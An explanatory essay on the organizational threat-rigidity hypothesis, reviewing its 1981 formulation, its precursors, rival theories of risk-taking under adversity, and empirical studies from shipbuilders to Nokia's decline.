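# Threat-rigidity: how organizations centralize and narrow their information in a crisis, and whether they would do so through an AI system

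## The threat-rigidity hypothesis of 1981

Threat rigidity is the hypothesis in organization theory that people, groups and organizations under threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people, and so fall back on what they already know how to do, whether or not it suits the new situation. Barry Staw and two of his doctoral students, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton, named and proposed it in *Threat rigidity effects in organizational behavior* (1981), a review article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Management researchers have cited the article for more than four decades. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of that later literature by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), found that it had lost fidelity to the theory's assumptions and core arguments. The original argument is more conditional than the version now commonly cited.

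### From threat to familiar response

Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, paraphrase the 1981 definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance that people, groups or organizations perceive as about to harm their vital interests. Because the harm must still be to come, a firm that has already lost its main customer is not threatened by that loss, though it may well be threatened by the consequences. The interests must also be vital, so a bank's refusal to renew a loan might count as a threat, but a late delivery doesn't. A crisis is a serious threat that people must respond to under time pressure and uncertainty.

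In the 1981 model, a threat leads to two parallel changes. The first is restriction of information, in which decision-makers use fewer sources and channels and send each other simpler messages. The second is constriction of control, in which influence over the decision passes to fewer people, usually those higher up. In an organization, this often happens through centralization, where decision rights move to a higher level, either by formal order or only in practice.

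An organization that uses few sources receives little information that would contradict its usual way of doing things, and when few people make the decisions, few are in a position to propose another way. Both changes therefore favor the well-learned response (psychologists also say "dominant response"), the action or routine that a person or organization has practiced most and produces most readily.

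Whether a practiced response works depends on how much the environment has changed. Suppose an airline is losing passengers on its main route and responds with its usual fare sale. If a rival has slightly undercut its fares, the sale will probably work. If a fast rail line has opened between the same two cities, the sale loses money and the passengers keep taking the train. *Threat Rigidity*, a doctoral dissertation by Martins (2017), adds these two outcomes to the original diagram as arrows from the response back to the threat, one for reducing the threat and one for intensifying it. The second arrow creates a loop in which a bigger threat causes more narrowing and tightening, making the mistake harder to see as losses grow.

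Martins questions the side-by-side arrangement of information and control, arguing that restriction of information comes first and sets off the tightening of control. In this account, top managers facing a crisis worry about what is leaking across the organization's boundaries and try to contain it. Martins found strong links among the components of a revised model in a survey of 210 foreign-trade professionals in Brazil, but links among questionnaire answers can't establish which component came first.

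### Three levels, three mechanisms

Staw and colleagues argued that the same effect appears in individuals, groups and organizations, but they proposed a different mechanism for each.

In individuals, the hypothesis attributes rigidity to stress. A person under threat notices the dominant cues in a situation but misses peripheral ones, relies on prior expectations, and has trouble taking in anything new. A set of unsigned class notes on the article, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), adds that people fail to heed warnings or follow directions. According to *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Psych Safety's summary for practitioners, the evidence came from experiments on stress, most of them from the 1940s and 1950s. Constriction of control is hard to identify in individuals because one person has no hierarchy in which influence could move upward, and the individual effects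 listed in the class notes all concern perception and behavior.

In groups, the mechanism is pressure to agree. When members blame the threat on something outside the group and expect to overcome it, they draw together, support the existing leader and press one another toward a single view. When they blame the group itself or expect to lose, the prediction roughly reverses. Reaching agreement under this pressure usually means ignoring divergent solutions and discounting members who keep disagreeing, so the group uses less information. It also gives the dominant members more control.

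The support for this came from research on cohesion and conformity, which led Staw and colleagues into a dispute with the psychologist Irving Janis. Janis had attributed a series of policy disasters to "groupthink", in which close-knit groups of decision makers suppress their doubts to stay united, and he treated cohesion as the root cause. Staw and colleagues observed that every one of Janis's cases also involved an external threat, and suggested that the threat might start the process. They cited an experiment in which raising a group's cohesiveness did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. This is a good argument against cohesion as a sufficient cause, but weaker support for the role of threat. If cohesion and threat were both present in all the cases, the cases can't separate their effects, and an experiment that varies only cohesion doesn't show what threat would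 have done.

For organizations, the proposed mechanism is largely overload. The typical threats are scarce resources, stronger competition or a shrinking market. Managers receive more messages than the organization's channels can handle, and they cope by relying on what they already know and keeping communication simple. Control tightens as authority moves up the hierarchy and procedures become more formal. Organizations also conserve resources by cutting costs and pressing for efficiency, a response with no close counterpart at the other two levels. Staw and colleagues drew on studies of organizations in crisis and in retrenchment, and called these changes together a "mechanistic shift". A mechanistic organization runs on fixed roles, written rules and orders from above.

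The 1981 article is a review of other people's studies and presents no new data. It acknowledges that these studies used overlapping but not identical notions of threat and control, and that this made its conclusions more speculative than desired.

That admission matters because an experimenter who puts a volunteer under stress and a researcher who describes a firm with a shrinking market may both write about "threat", but they have observed different things. Stress, pressure to agree and overload could each occur without the others. For example, a company's managers might be calm while its communication channels are overloaded. So evidence of narrowed attention in a laboratory gives only modest support to a claim about head offices, which needs evidence of its own. Psych Safety treats the parallel across levels as well argued but not demonstrated, which seems right.

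### Penn Central, Chrysler and the *Saturday Evening Post*

Staw and colleagues illustrated the organizational argument with three American companies. *How a Threatening Situation can turn Leaders into A**holes*, a newsletter article on leadership, quotes their sentence about the companies in full.

The Penn Central Railroad, formed by the merger of two old rivals, the Pennsylvania and the New York Central, kept paying dividends until its cash flow had dried up. It went bankrupt in 1970, which Time's *Business* called the largest financial collapse in the history of American companies. Paying dividends was a very well-learned response. Time's *Railroads*, an article on the merger, described the Pennsylvania's 114 years without missing a dividend as its proudest tradition. Toward the end, the parent company was paying dividends with borrowed money. The case is a vivid example of habit under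 threat, but it fits poorly with the prediction that threatened organizations conserve their resources, because Penn Central was distributing its resources to shareholders.

During an oil crisis, as gasoline prices rose, the carmaker Chrysler kept up long production runs of its largest cars, which burned the most fuel, until unsold stock overflowed its lots. Staw and colleagues noted in passing that these runs were efficient. Because the market for the cars had gone, that efficiency made the unsold stock build up faster.

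The magazine *Saturday Evening Post* kept raising its prices as its circulation fell. This example comes closest to showing the loop. Raising the price is the obvious remedy for a publisher short of revenue, but it tends to drive away readers, and the magazine was already losing them.

The three cases illustrate the hypothesis but are thin evidence for it. Each was chosen with its bad ending already known, and a company that stuck to its routine under threat and survived would not have been included. The cases also bear on only one step in the hypothesis. Nothing in them indicates that managers at Penn Central or Chrysler consulted fewer sources than before, or that decisions moved up. Penn Central's directors might have understood the position exactly and paid the dividend anyway to reassure lenders. Martins complains that the 1981 article uses one name for two behaviors, keeping to the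 present course and going back to an earlier one. The examples cover only the first, since all three companies carried on with what they were already doing.

### What Charles Hermann had proposed in 1963

The idea that danger narrows both communication and authority predates 1981. Charles Hermann, who had studied international crises, published *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations* in the same journal in 1963; Boin (2008) reprints it in *Crisis Management*. Hermann defined a crisis as something that threatens an organization's high-priority values, leaves little time to respond, and comes as a surprise. He set out fourteen propositions about what happens next.

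Two of Hermann's proposals directly anticipate the later hypothesis. He proposed that in a crisis an organization collects and distributes information through fewer channels. This need not conflict with reports that people in crises are overwhelmed by messages, because the remaining channels may carry far more than people can handle. He also proposed that authority contracts, by which he meant any of three things: decisions move to a higher level, fewer people take part in them, or the same few people have to decide more often. The last is not centralization in the ordinary sense. The United States Patent Office, one of Hermann's examples, had a growing backlog and was losing the trained staff who could rule on applications, so fewer people faced more decisions even though no one at the top had taken control.

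Hermann then linked the two. When authority contracts, the people who still hold it come under more stress, and leaders under stress use fewer channels, so narrowing authority narrows information further. This is nearly the reverse of the order Martins prefers. Hermann's example is the French General Staff in August 1914. When the Germans attacked, General Joseph Joffre and his staff held to their planned offensive and neglected warnings from field commanders that the Germans were about to envelop them. Hermann used the case to make a point about communication, but it includes a small group and a rehearsed plan as well as a closed channel.

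His evidence was mostly of this kind, with a few numbers, and Hermann called it illustrative, not conclusive. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, studying how the US State Department handled problems, found that officials consulted fewer people as time pressure rose, a result significant at the .02 level. Pruitt also found that the more danger a problem posed to American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response. But greater danger also went with more coordination. If that holds generally, time pressure reduces the number of people involved while danger increases it, and grouping the two under "crisis" hides the difference.

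The 1981 article was broader in scope than Hermann's work, which was about organizations and used small-group experiments only as supporting material. The larger change was that Staw and colleagues set out to explain why organizations fall back on familiar responses, whereas Hermann had explained how they break down. His causal chain ends in withdrawal, which includes absenteeism, resignations, missed deadlines and units that stop cooperating. Rigid problem-solving appears in his account as one of several symptoms of stress among leaders.

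The two accounts also differ on conflict. Hermann expected it to rise inside an organization in crisis, but acknowledged that the psychologist John Lanzetta had found that disagreement and aggression in small groups fell as stress increased. Hermann suggested that independent small groups might differ from groups inside a larger organization, or that moderate and acute stress might have different effects. The 1981 model allows for both outcomes, because in it a group's cohesion depends on whom the group blames and whether it expects to win.

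### Rigidity can help

Hermann deliberately considered only the harm that crises do, while Staw and colleagues also considered when rigidity might help. They held that going back to a response that worked before may be exactly right when the environment has changed only a little, but that rigidity becomes dangerous when radical change makes past learning useless. They described the effect as two-edged because it raises both an organization's potential for survival and its potential for extinction. An organization that concentrates on its best-practiced routine depends more heavily on whether that routine still works.

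This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. A researcher must judge how radical a change was without considering how the organization fared. Otherwise, the researcher could call the change radical whenever the organization failed and incremental whenever it survived, and no outcome could count against the hypothesis.

Later writers have treated the condition unevenly. Amabile and Conti state it, then argue that the changes surrounding a major downsizing are radical enough for the hypothesis to predict harm. A later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, also keeps the condition, granting that learned responses sometimes work and warning only about large, new and unforeseen threats. In *Organizing for Resilience*, Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) remark in a footnote that the term has become pejorative, which its inventors clearly did not intend. Yet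 in their main text they list threat rigidity among the images of failure and decline that dominate the field.

At one point Martins drops the condition and calls the outcomes of threat rigidity "entirely counterproductive". The dissertation's abstract also reverses the 1981 model by having rigidity cause restricted information and concentrated control, rather than result from them. The order matters in practice because, if rigidity came first, giving decision makers more sources would only relieve a symptom. In the 1981 model, a threatened organization could remove much of the cause of its rigidity by keeping its sources open and its decisions spread out.

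## What counts as a threat

The 1981 model makes predictions only about people, groups and organizations under threat, so any test of it depends on how the researcher decides that a threat is present. Researchers sometimes measure stress, uncertainty, expected loss or missed targets instead, each of which often accompanies a threat but can also occur without one.

An accounting firm in the last week of tax season is under stress, but that week comes every year and nobody expects it to harm the firm. An oil company drilling one of fifty exploratory wells is uncertain about that well, but a dry hole would do the company no serious damage. A supermarket that throws away some fruit every week has an expected loss, which it has already built into its prices. A software company that planned to grow by 30% and grew by 25% has missed its target, but its owners are still richer than they were.

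An organization can be under threat without losing money, missing a target or facing much uncertainty, and its managers may be quite calm. Suppose a government guarantees a hospital's budget but announces that it will appoint the directors, whom the hospital has always chosen itself. This is a threat if the managers regard the hospital's independence as vital, and only an administrative change if they don't.

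### Who takes the blame

In the 1981 model, a group unites only if its members blame an outside cause and expect to succeed. If either belief is missing, members dissent, the leader's position weakens and control loosens. Psych Safety describes this as the part of the model that people usually forget.

When a restaurant may have to close within months, the staff's reaction can depend on what they blame and whether they think the restaurant can survive. If they blame the roadworks outside and expect to outlast them, they will probably back the owner and keep the menu. If they blame the roadworks but think the restaurant is finished, the cooks start looking for other jobs and become less willing to follow the owner's instructions. If they blame the menu, they may press for a new chef even though they think the restaurant can survive. A researcher who recorded only that the restaurant was under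 threat would average opposite reactions and might find no effect.

Whether a threat is external is a separate question from who is blamed for it. If a big customer leaves because the firm's product was faulty, this is still an external threat by the 1981 definition, because the departure happens outside the firm. But the managers may well blame themselves.

Blaming outside causes can make an individual executive more willing to change course, whereas the 1981 account predicts that a group that blames outsiders will unite behind its existing view. Hayward and Shimizu, in *De-commitment to losing strategic action* (2006), compared 68 firms that had sold off acquisitions with 68 that had not. Chief executives were more likely to give up a poorly performing acquisition when they could explain its failure without incriminating themselves. Both can be true, because a single bad acquisition need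 not threaten the whole firm, and an executive protecting a reputation is not a group under pressure to agree. But the result is evidence against a general rule that blaming outsiders makes leaders persist.

### Two theories that predict change

Two older theories seem to predict the opposite of rigidity. One is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) explains that, under this theory, people facing a loss give too little weight to the danger of losing more and too much to the chance of getting back to where they were. So they take risks that they would refuse if they were ahead.

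In the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers have an aspiration level, a standard of performance they regard as satisfactory. When results fall below it, they search for a remedy and change something, which researchers call failure-induced change. Cyert and March expected managers to search first close to the problem and to current practice, and to widen the search only if they found nothing suitable, so the early stages may look much like rigidity.

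Strategy researchers often treat prospect theory and the behavioral theory as one, because both predict more risk-taking below some standard. But Audia and Greve (2006) point out in *Less Likely to Fail* that prospect theory uses the status quo as its standard, while the behavioral theory uses the firm's own past or the performance of comparable firms.

### A firm 10% below its profit target

Suppose a furniture maker planned to earn a profit of $100 million this year but now expects $90 million. It can keep its current range and earn the $90 million, or launch a new range that is equally likely to raise profit to $100 million or cut it to $80 million. On average, the two options earn the same.

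Applying prospect theory requires a reference point. If the managers use the target, keeping the range means a sure shortfall of 10, and launching means an even chance of a shortfall of 0 or 20. In the theory, each extra million of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain grows with the square root of the shortfall. Keeping the range then causes √10, or about 3.2, units of pain, while launching causes half of √20, or about 2.2, on average, so the managers launch the new range.

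If the firm earned $80 million last year and the managers compare themselves with that, their choice reverses, even though nothing else about the firm has changed. Keeping the range is now a certain gain of 10, and launching offers an even chance of gaining 20 or nothing. The same arithmetic gives 3.2 units of satisfaction for keeping and 2.2 for launching, so the managers keep the range. Bromiley and Rau, in *Some Problems in Using Prospect Theory to Explain Strategic Management Issues*, argue for reasons of this kind that prospect theory doesn't justify general hypotheses about firms' performance and risk-taking. In their view, strategy researchers have applied its core ideas, including reference points, incompletely.

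In the behavioral theory, the shortfall sets off a search. The managers study their costs, talk to retailers and adopt something, which might be the new range or a cheaper timber supplier. The theory predicts change without specifying how risky it will be. The problem can also disappear without any remedy, because aspiration levels adapt. For return on equity, Audia and Greve got the best fit to their data by giving the old aspiration level a weight of only 0.1 and recent performance the rest. With those weights, the furniture maker's standard for next year would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 90, or $91 million, and it would have no shortfall if it then earned that amount.

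To apply the threat-rigidity hypothesis, we also need to know whether the shortfall endangers anything vital. If the furniture maker has plenty of cash and no debt, it probably doesn't, and the hypothesis makes no prediction. Suppose instead that the bank may recall its loans if profit falls below $92 million. The managers may well see this as a threat. The hypothesis then predicts that they will consult fewer people, that the chief executive will take over decisions division heads used to make, and that the firm will turn to its usual remedy, perhaps a spring discount on the existing range.

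All three theories apply to the case with the bank loan, and they disagree. With the target as reference point, prospect theory predicts a gamble on a new range, the behavioral theory predicts a search, and the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts the discount with little searching. The theories also make predictions about different things. A familiar action can be very risky, as Chrysler's long production runs were, and for a company that launches a new range every year, another launch would be the rigid response. Prospect theory doesn't predict how many people take part in the decision. So a study that measures only how much risk a firm took can't show which theory is right, and most studies have measured risk. De Schryver, in *A Revisit to the Cultural Research Methodology*, argues that the debate persists because researchers have concentrated on risk-taking, which is rare in adversity,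 and neglected the conservative activities that people in organizations engage in most.

### Distance from failure

Audia and Greve offered a way to predict whether a performance shortfall leads to caution or risk-taking. They found only six earlier studies of how performance below an aspiration level affected firms' risk-taking. Four linked it to more risk-taking, and the other two linked it to less, contrary to their researchers' predictions.

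Audia and Greve's explanation builds on work by James March and Zur Shapira, in which managers shift their attention between the aspiration level, or target, and the survival point, the level of performance at which the organization fails. Audia and Greve proposed that managers attend to whichever is nearer, and that a large stock of resources lowers the survival point. If the furniture maker could survive on profits of $40 million, a profit of $90 million is much nearer the target, and managers see a shortfall to make up. If it would fail at $85 million, the same profit is nearer the survival point, and managers see another loss as a step toward failure.

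They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders, using 178 yearly observations from between 1974 and 1995. They measured risk by factory expansion, which was risky because shipyard equipment is specialized, demand for ships fluctuates and these firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. They measured resources by number of employees, which ranged from 538 at the smallest firm to 78,104 at the largest.

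Small firms became more cautious as their performance fell further below its past level, while large ones either took more risk or did not respond. When return on equity was ten percentage points further below that level, the estimates imply about 7% less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31% more at the largest. The size at which the response changes direction is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 1,500 to 6,600 employees depending on the measures of profit and expansion. Falling behind other shipbuilders had no effect, which suggests that a missed target matters only if managers actually use it.

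This is good evidence that the same shortfall can have opposite effects, although it comes from one industry and few firms. It is weaker evidence of rigidity in the 1981 sense. Audia and Greve allow that managers of small firms may have failed to think of risky options, or may have considered and rejected them. They had no data on how many sources the managers consulted or who made the decisions. Their additional analysis somewhat favors the second explanation, because expansion significantly raised the share of cash going to interest payments in small firms but not in large ones. Even a well-informed manager of a small shipyard might therefore have declined to expand. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, also attribute reluctance to innovate under threat partly to perceived risk and anticipated regret, which can deter a manager who has overlooked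 nothing.

### Losing resources and losing control

William Ocasio made an early attempt to reconcile the theories in a working paper, *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*. According to George and colleagues, he argued in 1995 that prospect theory covers choices whose options and odds are well specified, while the threat-rigidity hypothesis covers those whose odds are unknown. The furniture maker's even chance belongs to the first type, but few real managers launching a new product could state their odds so exactly. Another attempt divides threats by what the organization stands to lose.

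Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber extended this in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001) by associating prospect theory with losses of tangible resources, such as money, and the threat-rigidity hypothesis with losses of control over the environment. They compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with one in which the effect also depends on the organization's characteristics. Threats had the predicted effects in both models, but opportunities did not. This supports separating the two kinds of loss, but it also suggests that the effects of opportunities are not simply the opposite of the effects of threats.

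Managers seem to distinguish the two dimensions, though imperfectly. In 1987, Susan Jackson and Jane Dutton, who co-wrote the 1981 article, defined a threat as a negative situation in which loss is likely and one has little control. George and colleagues report that in later studies of how managers interpret events, ratings of the resource and control dimensions correlated at between .50 and .56, so either rating accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the other. A study that combines them into a single measure of threat would therefore mix conditions that, on this account, push managers in opposite directions.

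George and colleagues applied the distinction to legitimacy, an organization's standing with the outsiders whose approval it needs. They proposed that managers depart from accepted practice when they expect to lose resources and conform to it when they expect to lose control. When Wisconsin cut its funding for its university system, the university adopted an unconventional form of budgeting. Pharmacists whose professional autonomy was challenged behaved in ways their profession approved of. When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to do both at once, but separately. The furniture maker might show its bank a conventional plan for cutting costs while a separate team develops the new range.

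The proposal is plausible, but it would be easy to fit to almost any outcome. If a researcher decides which kind of loss the managers faced only after seeing what they did, both conformity and departure will confirm it. George and colleagues illustrate their propositions with other people's work but don't test them. One illustration also fits the 1981 hypothesis badly. They describe firms in Eastern and Central Europe that struggled for a sense of control after the planned economies ended and copied Western ways of organizing. These firms conformed, but by doing something new to them, whereas rigidity in the 1981 sense means relying on the organization's own well-learned responses.

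Experiments on individuals raise doubts about the effect of losing control. Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2015), in *Loss of control stimulates approach motivation*, found that people deprived of control became energized and more motivated to achieve their goals. This doesn't directly refute threat rigidity, because a person can pursue a goal energetically by the usual method. Laycock's experiments for a doctoral thesis came closer to a refutation. They linked the threat directly to the decision, because an unrelated threat might merely distract people from it. Participants under threat performed worse, but they responded more to short-term rewards and were less likely to persist with a given choice. In another task, with changing and unreliable rewards, threat made participants learn faster from feedback and also rely more on what they currently believed. Laycock concluded that the results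 run contrary to threat rigidity. They show that a threat can damage decisions without making people repeat themselves, at least when one person is choosing and feedback comes quickly, both of which are rare in a head office.

The same distinction may affect whom people turn to. Srivastava (2015), in *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations*, distinguishes gain or loss from degree of control and hypothesizes that the two affect contact among colleagues differently. If so, the kind of threat would affect the information side of the 1981 model as well as the final decision.

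Field evidence on strategic decisions gives little support to any single theory. Shimizu's *Prospect theory, behavioral theory, and the threat-rigidity thesis* (2007) followed firms' decisions over time about whether to sell or keep units they had acquired. The study allowed organizational factors to alter the individual tendencies that prospect theory describes, and found that both levels influenced the decisions. The broader literature on missed and exceeded targets is also inconsistent. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a meta-analysis of 113 studies, attributes much of the conflict to differences in the feedback, the kind of action and the surrounding conditions. But a missed target isn't always a threat, so pooling more such studies can't show what threatened organizations do unless researchers first separate dangerous shortfalls from disappointing ones.

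### Stress that comes from growth

Success can put an organization under pressure. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues studied five Australian companies founded shortly before the global financial crisis. These companies grew rapidly while many others struggled. They experienced considerable internal stress, often of a positive kind, that was largely independent of outside events.

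Muurlink and colleagues argue that rigidity in such firms both causes trouble and results from it. Managers who respond to pressure by managing their staff's performance unresponsively are likely to create more stress, which adds to the original pressure. Evidence from five firms makes this loop believable but can't show how common it is. It is also unclear whether the firms were under threat. Rapid growth can endanger a company, for instance if wages fall due before customers pay, but a hectic and profitable year needn't. Muurlink and colleagues describe the 1981 theory as covering threats from inside or outside, while the original definition refers to an external event. They recommend a psychological model in which stress depends on how people appraise the demands on them, which would at least require researchers to ask managers whether they felt threatened.

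Definitions of threat differ, and Martins, citing earlier work, notes that few papers have tested the hypothesis empirically and that their results are mixed. The first item on the research agenda in DeBode and colleagues' 2025 review is to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigid responses. They also ask for studies that follow the effects over time and across levels. The threats they list include advancing technology, economic downturns, supply-chain disruptions and health crises. A new technology may take ten years to destroy a company's market, while a pandemic can close its offices within a week, so there is little reason to assume that managers would respond to both in the same way.

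## How threat narrows the information an organization uses

Researchers use the phrase "restriction of information" for at least four different things. Suppose a water company finds bacteria in its supply in the north of a city. The director may search for less information by no longer asking outside laboratories for advice. She may reduce the number of channels by ordering all the district engineers to report through the head of operations. Her staff may simplify their messages by sending her "north unsafe, south safe" instead of a table of readings. An engineer in the south may withhold bad news by not reporting a single bad reading he gets there.

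Each of these needs its own measure. Researchers can measure search by counting the sources a manager consults and the options she examines before deciding. They can measure channels by using email records to count the people and units that send her messages, and simplicity by comparing how many causes, options and doubts the messages mention before and during the threat. Withholding is the hardest to measure because email records don't include messages that nobody sent, so researchers have to find out what subordinates knew and compare it with what they reported.

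The four can also move in different directions. The head of operations may pass on more messages than all the engineers used to send, and the director may call six laboratories a day but still not hear what the engineer in the south is keeping quiet about. So evidence of one kind of narrowing is weak evidence of the others. Field researchers have rarely measured any of them. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) points out that tests of the hypothesis have used stand-ins for threat, such as a firm's return on assets, without examining how groups inside the organization saw the threat or what they did about it.

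### Sixty reports an hour

The 1981 model attributes the narrowing of information in organizations largely to overload. Suppose the water company's crisis room receives 60 reports an hour, and the director and her staff can read only 40. The backlog grows by 20 reports an hour. If they read the reports in order, one that arrives after three hours waits an hour and a half, and one that arrives after eight hours waits four hours.

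Most staff would stop the backlog from growing, either by dropping 20 of the 60 reports or by shortening them all so that each takes 60 seconds to read. The damage depends on what they leave out. Say the director believes that the contamination is confined to the north, but six of the 60 reports suggest it has reached the south. If the staff drop 20 reports at random, about four of the six will remain, making up a tenth of what the director reads. But a report of contamination in the south looks like a mistake to anyone who thinks the south is safe, so if the staff drop the reports that look like mistakes, they may drop all six and leave the director with 40 reports that agree with what she already believed.

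So overload leads to a familiar response only if people use their existing beliefs to select information. This extra assumption is plausible, since people in a hurry often have little else to go by.

Overload can also cause more overload. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, simulated an organization with a headquarters and a field staff. Headquarters answers every request, but the more commands it has to issue in a given time, the more of them are wrong. Wrong commands cause problems in the field, so the field staff send back new requests for decisions.

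If headquarters issues *x* commands in a period, the share that are wrong is

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((*x* − *a*)/*b*)),

where *a* is the load at which half the commands are wrong and *b* sets how gradually errors increase around that point. Each wrong command produces *K* new requests. If *u* new orders also arrive from above, the load after one trip to the field and back is *u* + *K* · *x* · *f*(*x*).

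When *a* = 60, *b* = 10 and *K* = 2, the load settles at about 36 commands with 30 new orders per period, and 8% of those commands are wrong. With only two more orders per period, the load never settles. It rises from 32 to 48 over the first seven rounds, then to 54, 69 and 132 in the next three, by which point nearly every command is wrong. For several rounds, the two cases look much alike. If *K* is below 1, the load can't keep growing like this, although a heavy flow of orders can still raise the error rate quickly.

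Hubbard and colleagues also linked many such units into a hierarchy. As they increased the flow of orders, accuracy stayed almost constant and then fell abruptly. An overloaded unit sent more queries to its superior, which became overloaded in turn and sent faulty commands to its other subordinates. Symptoms appeared well before the collapse. When the researchers replaced the middle level with a broker that steered work away from struggling units, the organization could handle more orders before it failed.

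The model is deliberately abstract, and its makers present it as a source of ideas to test, not as a prediction about any real organization. The error curve comes from simple laboratory tasks, and they concede that there is little conclusive evidence for anything as complex as a team decision. The model also only partly supports the threat-rigidity hypothesis. Its headquarters fails because it tries to answer every request, without narrowing its information at all, and it could avoid the collapse by ignoring some requests.

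### Groups that disregard what they hear

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested both halves of the 1981 model in *Group Decision Making Under Threat: The Tycoon Game* (1985). They studied 24 groups in a management simulation. Threat restricted the groups' information processing, as the model predicts, but it did not centralize influence within them.

At least in small groups, information can therefore narrow without control first passing to fewer people, the shift Hermann had proposed as one route to narrower information. An experiment with 24 groups could easily have missed a modest shift in influence, so the finding about information is more reliable than the finding about influence. The results are consistent with Martins's view that information narrows first, but they give no sign that tighter control then follows.

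De Wit's doctoral thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013), includes three experiments on how people use information from others during task conflict, meaning disagreement about the content of the work. De Wit defines threat psychologically. People feel threatened when a situation seems to demand more than they can cope with, and challenged when they think they can handle it.

In the first experiment, 40 volunteers wrote about a recent stressful event, half about one in which they had felt in control and half about one in which they hadn't. They then imagined disagreeing with two co-workers about an important decision. On a seven-point scale, those who had recalled a lack of control reported stronger intentions to keep their own view (4.62 against 3.86) and to rely on their own information (3.97 against 3.17). The disagreement was imaginary, though, and people may not behave as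 they say they would.

The second experiment gave 117 students a real problem to solve, called a hidden profile. In this kind of task, each group member holds different clues that point to a wrong answer, and only the combined clues reveal the right one. The students had to decide which of four people had caused a road accident. Each student's clues pointed to Mr. X, but the full set pointed to his son. Two supposed teammates, who were working for the experimenter, then supplied all the missing clues and either agreed that Mr. X was guilty or argued for two other suspects.

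Disagreement more than tripled the odds that a student would find the right answer rather than stay with Mr. X. But students who felt strongly threatened by the disagreement were about as likely to stay with Mr. X as students whose teammates had agreed. For each extra point on the threat scale, the odds of staying with Mr. X rather than choosing the son roughly doubled. The more threatened students also used fewer of their teammates' clues, although threat accounted for only about 11% of the variation.

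The third experiment repeated the task with 51 students and added measurements of blood flow that distinguish threat from challenge. Threatened students again held on to their first answer, whether threat was identified by self-report or by cardiovascular readings. The evidence on information use was weaker, because neither measure alone predicted how many of their teammates' clues students used. Students used the fewest clues when they both reported feeling threatened and had the matching physical reaction, but this pattern is based on about 40 people.

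These experiments are therefore better evidence of stubbornness than of restricted information. Every participant received all the clues, so none of the four kinds of narrowing had taken place. The loss came later, when students decided what to do with the clues. The cause is also less clear in the second and third experiments, because de Wit measured how threatened people felt but did not vary it. Struggling with the puzzle may have made some students feel more threatened, and those students would probably have done worse in any case.

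Laycock's threatened participants did not stick to their choices in this way, but they saw the result of each choice. De Wit's students made a single decision and could learn that it was wrong only from other people's arguments.

### What Nokia's top managers didn't hear

Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about a third in 2010. It sold its phone business to Microsoft a few years later. To find out what had gone wrong inside the company between 2005 and 2010, Vuori and Huy held 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

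Nokia was still gathering information from outside the company. Its strategists had good specifications of Apple's iPhone about a year before the launch. When a middle manager warned that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the email to his subordinates and wrote, "Please take action on this." According to a manager who worked close to him, he then raised the subject at every executive group meeting.

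The top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. One said his hair stood on end when he learned that the iPhone would use an operating system derived from Apple's computers. Another said that an executive who missed the quarterly targets would soon lose their job.

Middle managers were mostly afraid of their superiors and of one another. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive vice president once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganizations forced people to reapply for their own jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. They worried much less about Apple, and several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the time.

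Their superiors had encouraged this confidence by playing down the competition in public. One top manager knew that Symbian, Nokia's aging operating system, needed replacing, but was afraid that saying so would damage sales and morale. So bad news did not reach people lower in the company, just as it did not reach those at the top.

The top managers were frightened by the iPhone and demanded touch-screen phones quickly. Middle managers promised them even when they privately doubted they could deliver. One manager noticed an absurdly optimistic deadline in a meeting, felt his heart race at the thought of objecting, and kept quiet. A software unit that expected to be late waited for another unit to admit a delay first, so it could then claim an extra six weeks. Others hid poor results from usability tests or prepared demonstrations that faked progress. One recalled a supervisor telling people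 to move the points on a chart so the results would look better to senior executives. A software manager who wouldn't promise the impossible lost some of his responsibilities because, he said, somebody else always said yes.

As a result, the top managers believed that Nokia could catch up soon. One said that products were always a month or two from completion in conversation, but came out a year or two late. This belief explains much of the damage, because a six-month overhaul of the software makes little sense if the phone will be ready in two months. The executives kept putting the overhaul off, and the engineers kept patching Symbian. Nokia's first touch-screen phone came out about a year and a half late. The N97, launched in 2009 to beat the iPhone, worked badly, and its failure surprised top managers. None of the managers had real expertise in software, so they couldn't tell from a prototype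 how much work remained.

Vuori and Huy considered and rejected the explanation that the threat had made Nokia's top managers think narrowly. In their account, the managers made reasonable decisions based on false reports. They also object that the 1981 theory assumes people throughout an organization will perceive a threat in much the same way, which didn't happen at Nokia.

Filtered reports were probably the main problem, as the study concludes, but its interviews suggest that the top managers' thinking also contributed. One executive admitted believing the optimistic reports partly because the alternative, buying software from outside, was horrible to contemplate. The executives also promoted people who sounded confident and discounted those who raised problems. Subordinates withheld bad news from superiors who had made it clear they didn't want any.

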